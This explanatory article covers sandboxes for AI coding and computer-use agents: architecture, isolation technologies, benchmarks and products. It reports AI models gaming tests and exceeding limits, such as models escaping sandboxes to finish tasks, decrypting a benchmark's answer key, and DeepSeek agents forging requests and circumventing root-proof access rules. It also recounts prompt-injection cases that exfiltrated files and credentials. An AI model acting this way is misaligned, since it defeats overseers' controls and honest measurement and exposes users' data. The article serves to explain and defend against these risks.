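# Sandboxes for AI coding and computer-use agents: full access for users, risks for providers

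## What an agent sandbox is and whom it protects

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it chooses an action, such as running a command or clicking a button, reads the result and chooses again. A sandbox is the restricted computing environment in which those actions take place. Agents that write code or operate a computer usually get a nearly complete machine, with a file system, a browser and a shell (a window for typed commands), and they can install software on it. The provider, the company that offers the agent, isolates that machine from its own systems and from other customers' machines. Engineers confined untrusted programs this way long before language models existed. With agents, a model writes the untrusted program as it works, at the request of a customer the provider does not know and sometimes under the influence of text that neither the customer nor the provider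 wrote.

In less than four years, the sandbox went from an isolated workspace for one conversation to a persistent computer connected to its owner's email account. An early version was Code Interpreter for ChatGPT, which OpenAI announced in March 2023. TechCrunch described it as a working Python interpreter in a firewalled environment with some disk space. Users could upload files of up to 100 megabytes, and the firewall cut the code off from other users and the internet, as Latent Space recorded that year. In July 2025 OpenAI gave its ChatGPT agent its own computer, and VentureBeat reported that the agent could work across websites and connect to a user's Gmail. By January 2026 the agent company Manus was giving each task its own virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software. Meta released Muse, a personal agent with a dedicated virtual machine in Meta's cloud, on 8 September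 2026, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). OpenAI launched its rival, Dots, three weeks later. Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* that each Dot has a cloud computer its owner can open at any time. On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide, as it announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

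### Four parts and one request

An agent system can be divided into four parts. The model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. The harness is the ordinary program around the model, which sends it prompts, carries out or passes on the actions it chooses, and returns the results. The sandbox runs the code and holds the files. Outside services are everything else, such as websites, software repositories, an email account or a company database. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* divides the system in nearly the same way, but adds a log of everything that happened, called the session.

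Suppose a user uploads a spreadsheet of sales figures to an agent that runs on a provider's servers, and asks for a chart of the best-selling products. The provider's server copies the spreadsheet onto the sandbox's disk, first starting a sandbox if the conversation does not have one yet. The request goes to the model as text, together with the earlier conversation and a description of the available tools. The model responds with more text, in this case a short program that opens the spreadsheet, adds up the sales and draws the chart. The model cannot run the program itself. Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam (2026) stress in *From model to agent*, their account of OpenAI's hosted containers, that a model "only proposes a tool call".

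The harness extracts the program from the model's output and sends it to the sandbox, where the program runs, reads the spreadsheet from the disk and saves the finished chart there. The harness then passes whatever the program prints back to the model. OpenAI's system cuts long output to a limit that the model sets, keeping the beginning and the end. If the program fails, for example because a column has an unexpected name, the model reads the error and proposes a corrected version. The loop ends when the model answers without requesting another command. The user then receives the answer and the chart, which the server fetches from the sandbox's disk.

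In *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities*, a technical brief for the security company Trend Micro, Park reconstructed much the same route inside ChatGPT's data-analysis feature, formerly called Code Interpreter. A small web server in the sandbox receives the user's files and the model's Python code, passes the code to a separate process that runs it, and sends the results back to OpenAI's servers.

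Xu and colleagues advise developers to leave large tables in the container and let the model query only the rows it needs, which is faster and cheaper. The sandbox then holds a complete copy of the user's spreadsheet, most of which the model may never read. The chart also required no outside service. If the user had wanted the figures in euros at today's rate, or asked the agent to email the chart to a colleague, some part of the system would have had to contact another company's computer, perhaps with a password. Most of the difficult design choices arise when a task needs this kind of outside access.

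Agents that operate a graphical desktop run the same loop with different actions. OpenAI describes its computer-using model as clicking, scrolling and typing until it judges the task complete or needs the user to do something, such as enter login details.

### Terms for the boundary

Providers build the boundary around a sandbox from a few standard components. A container is an isolated group of processes that shares the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system through which programs reach files, memory and the network. gVisor, a software layer from Google, handles a container's requests to the kernel (system calls) itself, so few of them reach the host's kernel. A microVM is a small, fast-starting virtual machine with its own kernel; Firecracker is the best-known software for running microVMs. Products use these components in different combinations. Anthropic's *How we contain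 Claude across products* reports that Claude.ai, the company's chat service, runs code in a gVisor container. Meta's *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes a virtual machine for each Muse user, with a container inside it for the agent's own work.

Egress control is a set of rules on where the sandbox can send data, which the provider enforces at a point outside the agent's reach. The rules are often an allowlist, a list of the only permitted destinations. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, an email or a file, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user.

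### Hosted sandboxes and the user's own computer

Whom a sandbox protects depends largely on where it runs. When Claude, Anthropic's model, runs code in claude.ai, the code runs on Anthropic's servers and the files disappear when the session ends. Anthropic writes that its concerns there are the traditional ones of a hosting company, which are protecting its own infrastructure and keeping tenants (the many customers whose sandboxes share its hardware) separate. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs on the developer's machine with access to files, the shell and the network, so the customer's machine is at risk. Claude Cowork, a product for general office work, also runs on the user's desktop, but it executes code in a local virtual machine that can access little beyond the folder the user has selected.

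Hosting also has practical advantages apart from safety. SiliconANGLE (2026), in an article on the sandbox company Ona, noted that agents in a cloud sandbox can run for days if the task requires it, whereas agents on a workstation stop when its owner switches it off. Ona also deletes sandboxes when they are no longer needed, while developers tend to take longer to clean up their own machines.

Hosted and local setups are less distinct than they were. Dots can, with permission, work directly on the owner's laptop as well as on their cloud computers. In the service described in *Introducing the Agents API* (2026), OpenAI runs the harness, but developers can place the sandbox with OpenAI, with a partner company or on their own infrastructure. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes a choice between Anthropic's cloud and the customer's. With a self-hosted sandbox, one company runs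 the loop that issues commands to a machine another company owns.

### What each party can lose

Users have much more at stake than they did in 2023. A sandbox at Manus holds the attachments the user uploaded, the files the agent produced, and configuration data that can include access tokens, which work much like passwords for other services. Muse's virtual machine holds more. Sheasha describes it as storing all the data and credentials for any service the user connects, and Meta's bug bounty page, which offers rewards for reporting flaws, lists email, calendar, messaging, browsing and third-party accounts among those services. An intruder in such a machine could read and send the user's email. An outside researcher reported a flaw that could have let an attacker into a user's dedicated virtual machine, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability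 Found* (2026).

Users can also expose their own data by accident. Someone who receives a shared Manus task sees only the conversation and the finished output. But a collaborator the user invites to the task can use the agent to read and change the files in the sandbox. Manus advises users to start a new task if the old one contains anything private.

Park wrote that the code and data in ChatGPT's sandbox were not usually an attacker's main target, because they were not sensitive. Attackers wanted the user's conversations, stored memories and uploaded documents. This is a fair description of a sandbox that lasts about as long as a conversation, but it fits a personal agent's machine poorly, because the user's documents and credentials make up much of what is on that machine.

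The worst loss for the provider is control of its production systems, meaning the internal databases, networks and services on which its other products depend. It can also leak material it never intended to publish, such as instruction files or the names of unreleased products, if its engineers left any in the sandbox. Other tenants are in the weakest position because they share hardware with a stranger's agent and cannot inspect the boundary between them. If that boundary fails, they may lose whatever is in their own sandboxes through no fault of their own.

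Outsiders, including people who have never used an agent, can also be harmed, such as the owner of a website that a careless agent damages or a friend whose emails are in a user's inbox. Xu and colleagues list contact with sensitive third-party systems among the risks of giving a container unrestricted internet access.

The user and the provider want the same thing on most of this, but they differ over the sandbox's own contents. A user can open every file in the sandbox without endangering other customers, but may well learn something the provider would rather keep private.

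### Three questions about a sandbox

A report that someone has "broken" a sandbox can mean that code escaped, that data leaked, or that the user read what was inside. The last of these is often not a failure.

An escape occurs when a program in the sandbox begins to act on the host machine, the provider's internal network or another tenant's sandbox. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, drew on internal posts and an anonymous source at Meta to report that the company's engineers found several flaws in the weeks before Muse's launch. At least one could have let an ordinary user reach sensitive internal databases. Several of the flaws were in the Linux virtualisation software on which Muse runs. On 27 August, less than two weeks before release, Meta began a hardening effort that included restricting the network destinations that the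 agents' host machines could reach. The source told Koebler that some of the protections were "half-baked" and that many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. That is one employee's judgement, and a Meta spokesperson said the company was proud of its work to make Muse safe, secure and private. The internal posts are harder to discount, because in them Meta executives acknowledged a sudden spike in reported escapes.

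A sandbox can leak data even when no code escapes its virtual machine. Anthropic describes such a case in Claude Cowork, which a third party disclosed to it. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The egress control allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's own address, which the product must reach to function. Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding a check that accepts only requests carrying the session's own credential.

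Manus deliberately lets its customers read and change what is inside their sandbox. They can take root access (full administrator rights), alter system files or even format the disk, and the company states that none of this affects anything outside that sandbox. *I asked Meta’s Muse for its filesystem* (James, 2026) describes how a Muse user, Peter James, obtained a 6.8-gigabyte copy of what appeared to be the file system of his own session's environment. Having this copy is not evidence that he could reach Meta's databases or another person's Muse.

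Meta offers researchers $300,000 for a bug that allows an escape from the virtual machine, and up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects a single user.

### Where the danger comes from

Anthropic groups the risks to its agents by origin: user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers. Misuse can be careless as well as malicious, as when a user has the agent run a destructive command without understanding it. External attackers work through the agent's tools, files and network connections, using either prompt injection or conventional attacks on the software around the model.

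Model misbehaviour means a harmful action that nobody requested. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test, and recognise which benchmark they were taking and decrypt its answer key. Its engineers do not expect the problem to fade as models improve. They argue that a more capable model makes fewer plain mistakes but is also better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

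Incidents do not always fit one category. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher playing the attacker emailed a colleague what looked like a routine task for Claude Code, with an instruction to send cloud-service credentials to an outside address buried among the steps. The colleague ran the task, and the agent complied in 24 of 25 repetitions. The attacker wrote the instruction, but the legitimate user gave it to the model, so a safeguard that looks for departures from the user's wishes could not detect it.

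Cases like this are the main argument for relying on the sandbox first and the model's judgement second. Training and filters lower the odds of a successful attack. On a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, and in 5 to 6% of cases when they could adapt over 100 attempts. But a credential that never enters the sandbox can't leak from it, whether because of a careless user, an over-eager model or a thief. Security engineers use "blast radius" for the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. Anthropic rates claude.ai's blast radius as minimal, but acknowledges that the agent can do much less without a lasting workspace or access to the user's files.

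## What full access lets an agent do

A fixed set of tools covers only the work its designers foresaw. An agent with only a calculator, web search and a PDF reader cannot unpack an archive or convert a video. On a general-purpose computer, it can write the missing tool as a short program or install an existing one, then run it, read any error messages and try again.

*Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that installed extra software while working on a chemistry problem. The model had to predict the properties of compounds from their names. Its tools were a shell, a file editor and a command for declaring the task finished, and the sandbox held little more than Python and some scientific libraries. The model first installed a chemistry package, which clashed with other software on the machine and would not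 load. It then installed Java and a library that turns chemical names into molecular structures.

A general machine can also need less storage and memory than a specialised one. Researchers who test coding agents often prepare a separate disk image for each task with its software preinstalled, and a large collection can fill 6 terabytes. Cheng and colleagues used one 1.1-gigabyte image for every task, because the model installed whatever else it needed. Each sandbox used about 200 megabytes of memory at its peak, so 512 of them took up 5% of the memory of one large server.

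### One bug, step by step

Suppose a developer has a small Python program that totals household spending by month, but it leaves out purchases made on 29 February. She asks a hosted coding agent to fix it.

The work starts with a copy of her project. Anthropic's hosted service copies the project to a virtual machine and runs any customer-supplied setup script before Claude begins. The agent then searches the files for the code that handles dates. It would normally use the shell for this, but it can search without one if the provider offers separate tools for searching and reading files.

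The program needs a library for reading bank statements, which the sandbox lacks. If the sandbox bans package installation, the task stops here because the program won't start. A missing network connection usually stops it too, since packages come from public online software registries.

Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had both problems in 2025. In *What environment does Codex Cloud (May 2025) support*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reported that the sandbox could not compile the project because it had no .NET tools. Another could not run tests because the container failed to reach the registry. When a user complained in a second thread, *CODEX don't allow apt-get*, the replies explained that installation did work in the setup script, which ran before the network went off. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the setup script has full internet access, and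 the agent then takes over with none by default. OpenAI's standard container comes with tools for Python, Rust, Go, Java and several other languages, according to DigitalOcean's *Codex Universal* (2026), but no standard image can include every library a project might use.

With the library installed, the agent writes a small test that enters a purchase on 29 February and checks the month's total. **A read-only disk** would stop the task here, because the agent could not save the test or the later correction. It could only describe the change in its answer. Running the test requires a shell or another tool that executes code, so an agent that can only read and edit files would have to guess the result.

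The test fails, and the error message points to a line that assumes February has 28 days. The agent corrects the line and runs the project's older tests. One of them now fails because the yearly report made the same assumption, so the agent fixes that too. An agent that could not run code might have found the first mistake by reading, but it could easily have missed the second.

Finally, the agent sends its changes to the code-hosting site GitHub for the developer to review. This step needs the network again, unless software outside the sandbox collects the changed files. In Vibe Code Web, the hosted coding agent described in Mistral's *Sandbox environment*, only the changes on GitHub remain, because Mistral deletes the sandbox when the session ends.

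### Products from 2023 to 2026

The 2023 Code Interpreter could have done the middle part of this task if OpenAI had already installed the bank-statement library. Its successor is much closer to an ordinary computer. Willison (2026) tested the new features in January and found that they also worked in a free account (*ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*). ChatGPT could now run commands directly in Bash, the usual Linux shell, and write and test programs in ten languages besides Python. Willison found no OpenAI documentation for any of these features.

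| Date | Product | What the agent can run | Installing software | Internet access while it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Code Interpreter | Python | Not from the internet | None |
| January 2026 | ChatGPT containers, as Willison found them | Bash, Python and ten other languages | Python and JavaScript packages, through an OpenAI proxy | No direct connections; a separate tool downloads files |
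| January 2026 | Manus | Anything, with root access | Anything | Yes |
| Late 2026 | Codex cloud, from OpenAI | Shell commands in a container | In the setup script | Off by default; the customer can turn it on |
| Late 2026 | Claude Code cloud sessions, from Anthropic | Shell commands in a virtual machine | In the setup script or from package registries | By default, registries and other approved sites |
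| Late 2026 | Vibe Code Web, from Mistral | Shell commands on a Linux machine | By the agent, as needed | Outbound connections, with rate limits |

Manus can let users format the disk because it automatically replaces a sandbox that is beyond repair. It also recycles sandboxes that have been idle for 7 days, or 21 days on the Pro plan. If the user later returns to the task, Manus restores uploaded files and finished work to a new sandbox, but not temporary files or intermediate code.

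The late-2026 coding agents all have a shell, a writable disk and a way to install software. They differ mainly in network access, where providers must weigh convenience against the risk of leaks. Mistral's customers cannot yet set their own list of permitted sites.

### Working through the screen

Some software has no commands for an agent to run. A booking site may offer only a calendar to click on, and many office programs are designed to be used with a mouse. For such software, the harness takes a screenshot of the sandbox's desktop and sends it to the model. The model chooses an action, such as clicking at a particular position or typing a name into a box. The harness carries out the action and takes another screenshot.

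The model needs the new screenshot to find out what its click did, because a click doesn't return text describing the result, as a shell command usually does. The click may have opened the right form, but the page may still be loading, or a cookie notice may have covered the button.

A sandbox for computer use needs a graphical desktop and, for most tasks, a browser that displays pages as a person would see them. The agent can run elsewhere. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how quickly computer-use agents work, puts the desktop, its applications and the starting files in one sandbox and the agent in another. Only screenshots and requests for actions pass between them. When the agent stops, a separate program checks the final state of the desktop or the record of the agent's actions.

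Agents work more slowly through the screen than through a shell when a single command can complete the task. Renaming two hundred files takes one line in a shell, but on screen it takes several hundred clicks, and nearly every click requires a model call. Some products therefore offer both methods on one machine. Cursor's *Cloud Environment Setup* describes hosted coding agents that run on virtual machines and can operate a desktop if the machine uses one of two common families of Linux. An agent with both shell and desktop access can edit a web page in the shell, then open it in the browser to check that a new button works.

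### Measured gains

Cheng and colleagues tested whether a sandbox helps with work other than programming. They gave seven models problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biomedicine, questions about long documents, and instructions with strict conditions. Each model answered both without tools and with a sandbox that had internet access. Scores rose with the sandbox in 34 of the 42 combinations of model and subject. GPT-5 went from 87.8 to 97.9 in mathematics, and all seven models improved in physics. Long documents took fewer tokens (the fragments of text by which providers measure and bill usage) because the documents stayed on the sandbox's disk. Qwen3-Coder used about 13,000 tokens per question, down from 103,000. In most other subjects, models used more tokens with the sandbox.

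The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, did worse with the computer in four of the six subjects and fell from 46.0 to 32.5 in mathematics. It took almost twice as many turns as the other models but rarely ran a calculation or opened a file. After the researchers trained it inside the sandbox, its mathematics score rose to 53.3. Some scores also fell for stronger models, by 6.8 points for GPT-5 in biomedicine and 11.7 points for MiniMax-M2 in following instructions. The gains are large enough to take seriously, but they were measured against models with no tools, and a calculator and a search engine might have produced some of the same improvement.

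Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, came closer to isolating the value of code. They gave 14 models the same functions and had each model either request them separately in a fixed format or write a Python program that called them. On 309 tasks from a standard benchmark, 11 of the 14 models did as well or better with code, and two versions of GPT-5.6 gained 10.6 points each. The difference was clearest when a task needed many calls at once. When Claude Sonnet 5 requested functions separately, it began to leave some out at around 70 calls, but its programs still made all the required calls at 100.

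Three older OpenAI models scored 20 to 27 points lower with code. They made the same mistake in formatting line breaks, and their programs crashed. The test ended after a single program, so the models couldn't see the error message and correct the mistake, as they could in a normal agent loop. The functions were also stand-ins that only recorded each request. The experiment therefore measured whether models can express the right calls, and is weak evidence of how well they finish a real task.

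Code can also save tokens. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that copies a meeting transcript from Google Drive to a sales database. With separate tool calls, the whole transcript passes through the model twice, which can add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. A program can move the transcript directly. Anthropic calculates that an agent connected to many services could cut its token use from 150,000 to 2,000 this way, though these figures are illustrative, not measured. Anthropic adds that running the agent's code requires a secure sandbox, resource limits and monitoring, which direct tool calls don't need.

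The amount of memory in the sandbox can also matter. Segato's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* describes tests at Anthropic that ran one model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks for agents that work in a shell, under six resource settings. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting, in which the system killed a container as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended allocation. Nearly 4 of those points came from raising the allocation beyond three times the recommendation. Up to that level, extra memory prevented crashes but made no clear difference to the score, because most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway.

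One statistical task explains the later gain. Some models first installed several large data-science packages and ran out of memory before starting the problem. A small program written from scratch could also solve the task, so a tight memory limit favoured models that tended to write one. On SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from public software projects, five times the usual memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used Segato's method to choose limits that do not affect the results, and version 4.0 allows eight hours for every task. Commercial sandboxes have tighter limits. Qoder, for instance, gives its hosted agents 8 gigabytes of memory by default.

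### Where extra access brought no gain

Once an agent can run code, adding specialised tools seems to have little effect on its success rate. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex with three sets of tools: the full set, a shell with tools for reading files, and a single tool that runs code. They tested each on 93 computing tasks and 100 SWE-bench bugs, with three runs of each. Success rates differed by less than 3 percentage points, but costs varied more. For Claude Code, the single tool cost 24.6% less than the cheapest alternative on the computing tasks and 14.4% more on the bugs, though the second difference was not statistically significant. With the single tool, Claude had to write a program for every edit, and it spent the most extra money on bugs it failed to fix.

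Specialised tools used to matter more. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which such tools raised an agent's SWE-bench score by 10.7 points over a plain shell. Newer models appear to need them less.

Running the tests, which most developers would consider essential, helped two commercial agents surprisingly little in one study. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had three agents make 3,000 attempts at 200 SWE-bench bugs under five rules, from no execution of the project's code to unlimited execution. Unlimited execution raised the success rate of the commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, by an average of only 1.25 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Without execution, Claude Code used 56 to 62% fewer tokens and about half the time, while Codex saved almost nothing.

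The agents' own tests were part of the problem. Of the commercial agents' repairs that failed the official tests, 81 to 100% had passed the tests the agents chose to run. In more than half of cases, the agents made a single edit whether or not they could run code. Both findings are consistent with bugs that a strong model can fix by reading the code, and they do not show that execution is worthless on harder work. The restricted agents could also still search files through a shell, so the experiment did not test agents without a computer.

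Small differences in these studies need caution, both as evidence of an effect and as evidence of none. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that an agent's single-run score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Lin and colleagues ran each bug once under each rule, and only one of their six comparisons passed a formal test for equal performance. Segato's small SWE-bench difference is more reliable because it comes from ten runs of each of 227 problems.

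Network access can also raise an agent's benchmark score by letting it find existing fixes. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports Cursor's audit of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind. In 63% of its successes, the model had found the published fix instead of working one out. When Cursor removed the projects' histories and limited the network to package registries, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Finding an existing fix is useful to a working programmer, but a benchmark score obtained that way is poor evidence that network access makes an agent better at repairing bugs nobody has fixed before.

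### Why command filters are a weak boundary

A provider can't easily block dangerous commands while keeping the benefits of a shell, because many different commands can do the same damage. A filter that checks the text of each command against a forbidden list before it runs would have to anticipate all of them.

A list of permitted commands is stricter, but the commands a coding agent most needs can run arbitrary code. A programming language runs any program the agent writes, and a test runner executes whatever is in the test files. The agent needs at least one of these for the February task, but if either is on the list, the filter approves the command by name without checking the code it will run. ChatGPT's old sandbox had the same weakness. It officially accepted only Python, but Willison points out that Python could start shell commands.

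Yang and colleagues had the same difficulty in their experiments. Most of Claude Code's file tools duplicate shell commands, so an agent without those tools can do nearly the same work in the shell. They could not switch off Codex's editing tool and had to instruct the model to avoid it. In the logs they checked, the model used the tool 11 times in the restricted runs and 344 times in the unrestricted ones. The model complied well by this measure, but they acknowledge that the count would have missed equivalent edits made through the shell.

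Instructions alone are weaker still. Lin and colleagues told Claude Code not to run the projects' tests. It made no attempt to run them on more than 80% of bugs, but it tried so often on the rest that it averaged nearly 0.8 attempts per bug overall. About a quarter of the attempts failed because the machine lacked the necessary software.

That missing software worked as a partial boundary because it applied however the agent phrased its command. A proper sandbox does this deliberately. If its disk holds only a copy of the developer's project, no command run inside it can delete the original from that disk. If a device outside the sandbox blocks a connection, the connection fails whichever program requests it.

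Filters are still useful for catching accidents and deciding when an agent should ask its user for permission. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate controls in Codex. The sandbox mode determines what the agent is technically able to do, and the approval policy determines when it must ask first. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a framework for testing agents that work with images, combines a filter with runtime limits. It rejects programs that contain certain unsafe elements before they start, then restricts the files and memory available to the rest and stops any that run too long or produce too much output.

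## How the sandbox is isolated from other systems

Providers can't predict what an agent will run, so they design the sandbox to contain a hostile program with root access. Manus gives its users root access, and agents in other products may try to gain it themselves. In *From fork() to Fleet*, a talk on the kind of infrastructure he works on at OpenAI, Bhardwaj (2026) warns that an overzealous model might try to become root just to finish its task.

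Root is a user account, and its programs depend on the kernel like any others. A program that exploits a flaw in the kernel goes beyond root's access and can read the memory of every other process on that kernel. Even without such a flaw, root can switch off or replace most protective software inside the sandbox, so the provider has to enforce the important rules from somewhere root can't reach.

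DeepSeek has seen agents test such rules. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the company trains and evaluates its agents. One unit of the platform serves about 3 million sandboxes a day. Some agents searched the platform's logs for leaked answers to their tasks, and others tried to forge requests to the service that runs their commands. DeepSeek added access rules that apply even to root. One agent then tried to get around them through an obscure file-system function, and the attempt corrupted the file system and forced it to shut down.

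### One system call, three boundaries

The agent's program needs the kernel both to look up its own process ID and to save a line of text to a file.

In an ordinary container, the host's kernel handles the program's system calls, which are its requests to the kernel. The container gives the program a private view of the machine, so it may be process 1 inside the container and have a different number outside. But all containers on the host share the same kernel. shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* gives the example of a flaw in how the kernel reads a malformed network packet, which would affect all of them. Providers can reduce the risk with seccomp, a Linux filter that blocks selected system calls. Bhardwaj objects that nobody knows in advance which calls an agent's tools will need, and that a strict filter breaks legitimate work.

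gVisor intercepts the requests and passes them to its own kernel, the Sentry, which runs on the host as an ordinary program. The gVisor documentation explains that the Sentry looks up the process number in its own table and makes no call to the host kernel at all. Saving the file takes more work. A companion program, the Gofer, handles file access, and some calls do reach the host. An attacker who finds a flaw in the Sentry controls a tightly confined program and needs a second flaw to reach the host kernel. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* accordingly treats a Sentry flaw as notable but not, by itself, an escape. Bhardwaj accepts that this is harder to break than a container, but he worries that models are getting better at finding flaws and chaining them together.

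When a program in a microVM requests its process number, the sandbox's own Linux kernel supplies it without involving the host. When the program saves a file, this guest kernel works out which parts of the virtual disk to change and passes the change to a virtual machine monitor, a program on the host such as Firecracker. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the guest kernel gains full control of the guest only. To escape, the attacker also needs a flaw in the host's virtualisation software or in the code that imitates a disk or network card.

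The "micro" refers to the monitor, which imitates only a few devices and so has less code to attack. Amazon based Firecracker, announced in 2018, on crosvm, a monitor that Google engineers wrote to run Linux on Chromebooks. In crosvm, the code for the virtual disk has no network access and the code for the network card can't access the disk, so an attacker who takes over one does not automatically gain control of the other.

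Providers can also combine the layers. DeepSeek runs its containers inside larger virtual machines, so a program that escapes its container is still inside a virtual machine. The extra layer also limits the damage from accidents. One DeepSeek agent crashed a kernel when an ordinary text search read a special system file and triggered a bug. A crash like that stops every container on the same kernel.

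### Speed, memory and compatibility

Published start times for containers range from a few hundredths of a second to more than 17 seconds, mostly because researchers time different things. *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) found that runc, the standard program for launching containers, took 44 milliseconds on its own and 61 on a busy processor. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured 17.4 seconds for a container whose disk image was not yet on the machine, including 15 seconds to download and unpack its custom software.

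Segarra, Penna and colleagues (2026) compare gVisor and Firecracker more fairly in *Nanvix*. They started a small web server in each on the same machine, 1,000 times, and measured the time from the first request to the reply.

| Environment | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process, no sandbox | 3 ms | 19 ms |
| Firecracker, from a saved snapshot | 69 ms | 84 ms |
| gVisor | 161 ms | 1,186 ms |
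| Firecracker, from scratch | 1,055 ms | 1,098 ms |

*Tracekit Box* (2026) cites a 2020 paper by Firecracker's developers for boot times in the low hundreds of milliseconds. The times in the table are longer partly because they include network and web server setup. gVisor usually started quickly but was sometimes very slow, and it performed worse when many sandboxes started at once. One server could sustain about 9 new gVisor sandboxes per second, compared with 43 for Firecracker. However, Segarra and colleagues were promoting their own system and tested a May 2025 version of gVisor.

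Manus chose Firecracker after trying containers. According to Tizkova's *How Manus Uses E2B to Provide Agents With Virtual Computers*, Manus's Docker containers took 10 to 20 seconds to start, while Firecracker microVMs from the sandbox company E2B took about 150 milliseconds. E2B published this account to advertise its service, and Sivaraman's measurements suggest that much of the Docker delay may have come from downloading images. Manus also wanted a complete operating system where its agent could install applications.

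MicroVMs need more memory than containers. DeepSeek has run 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one server without trouble. In a microVM, the host and the guest may each keep a copy of the same file in memory, and the guest tends to hold on to memory it no longer needs. In a test, DeepSeek cut peak memory use by 40% by letting microVMs share one copy of their read-only files. Agents make the problem worse because their memory use is uneven. *ParaCell* (2026) sampled Claude Code's memory every second while it worked on SWE-bench bugs and found sharp rises and falls, which virtual machines adapt to poorly.

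gVisor can be cheaper to host. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, explain that it runs inside ordinary rented virtual machines, while microVMs need physical servers. DeepSeek does run its microVMs directly on physical servers, to avoid nesting one virtual machine inside another. gVisor has a speed penalty of its own. In a healthcare system described in *Caging the Agents* (2026), it added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and 20 to 40% to the time for reading files in sequence. Users would hardly notice either, since the model took between half a second and three seconds to respond.

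Compatibility used to be a stronger argument against gVisor, which has to reproduce every detail of Linux's behaviour that a program might depend on. *Sandlock* (2026) still cites compatibility as a problem for some build tools. Tencent's engineers ran 74,379 coding tasks in both ordinary containers and gVisor. The pass rate was 86.78% in containers. In gVisor it was 85.18% at first and 86.91% after the engineers fixed the faults they found. One fault had made a common terminal program use almost an entire processor core in each agent's sandbox. Two of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks still failed in gVisor but passed in containers.

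In September 2026 gVisor (2026) announced that it could also run full Linux desktop applications and systemd, the program that manages background services on most Linux machines. The announcement and Tencent's results both appeared on gVisor's own site, but a test as large as Tencent's is better evidence than a general warning about compatibility.

Bhardwaj advises new companies to start with microVMs, arguing that engineers can usually work around a performance problem but a company may never recover from a security breach. E2B, Vercel and Amazon's cloud services all use Firecracker for untrusted code, according to *SideKernel* (2026). But the industry has not settled on one approach. Anthropic uses gVisor for claude.ai, which also has to isolate unrelated users from one another.

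### Why a new machine appears so quickly

A new sandbox may have many gigabytes of software on its disk, but the provider doesn't have to copy any of it. Most providers use a technique called copy-on-write. Bhardwaj's talk describes a base disk image that new sandboxes share. If the image has three blocks, containing A, B and C, a new sandbox reads all three from it. When the agent changes B, the system stores the new version in a private block. That sandbox still reads A and C from the shared image, and other sandboxes still read the original B.

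Copy-on-write also reduces the work of saving, because the provider uploads only the blocks that have changed. In Bhardwaj's design, the save command can return before the upload finishes, so the agent can keep working. If the server fails before the upload is complete, the latest changes may be lost.

A machine with a ready disk still has to boot and start its programs. Providers can skip this step by restoring a snapshot of a running machine. gVisor's snapshots, called checkpoints, record the programs' memory and every process, open file and network socket. In tests published on gVisor's blog in November 2026, Jing Chen and colleagues restored a sandbox with 2 gigabytes of memory from a slow disk in 939 milliseconds, down from 5,106 in an earlier version. Restoring took 71 milliseconds when the checkpoint was already in the host's memory.

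The sandbox can start work before the restore is complete. According to gVisor's *Checkpoint/Restore*, programs resume once gVisor has restored the kernel's own state, and the rest of the memory loads in the background. If a program needs memory that has not loaded yet, gVisor loads it next.

Large snapshots take longer to restore. Sivaraman and colleagues timed 50 of them on their system and fitted a simple formula:

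restore time in seconds = 0.32 + 0.0031 × size in megabytes

Each extra 100 megabytes in a snapshot adds about 0.3 seconds to the restore time, whether or not the agent uses the software inside. Leaving out something the agent needs can add much more time. In one example, a small snapshot took 0.44 seconds to restore, but the program also needed PyTorch, a large machine-learning library, which took another 14.8 seconds to load from disk. The proposed solution is to keep several small snapshots and choose the one with the lowest expected total loading time for each program.

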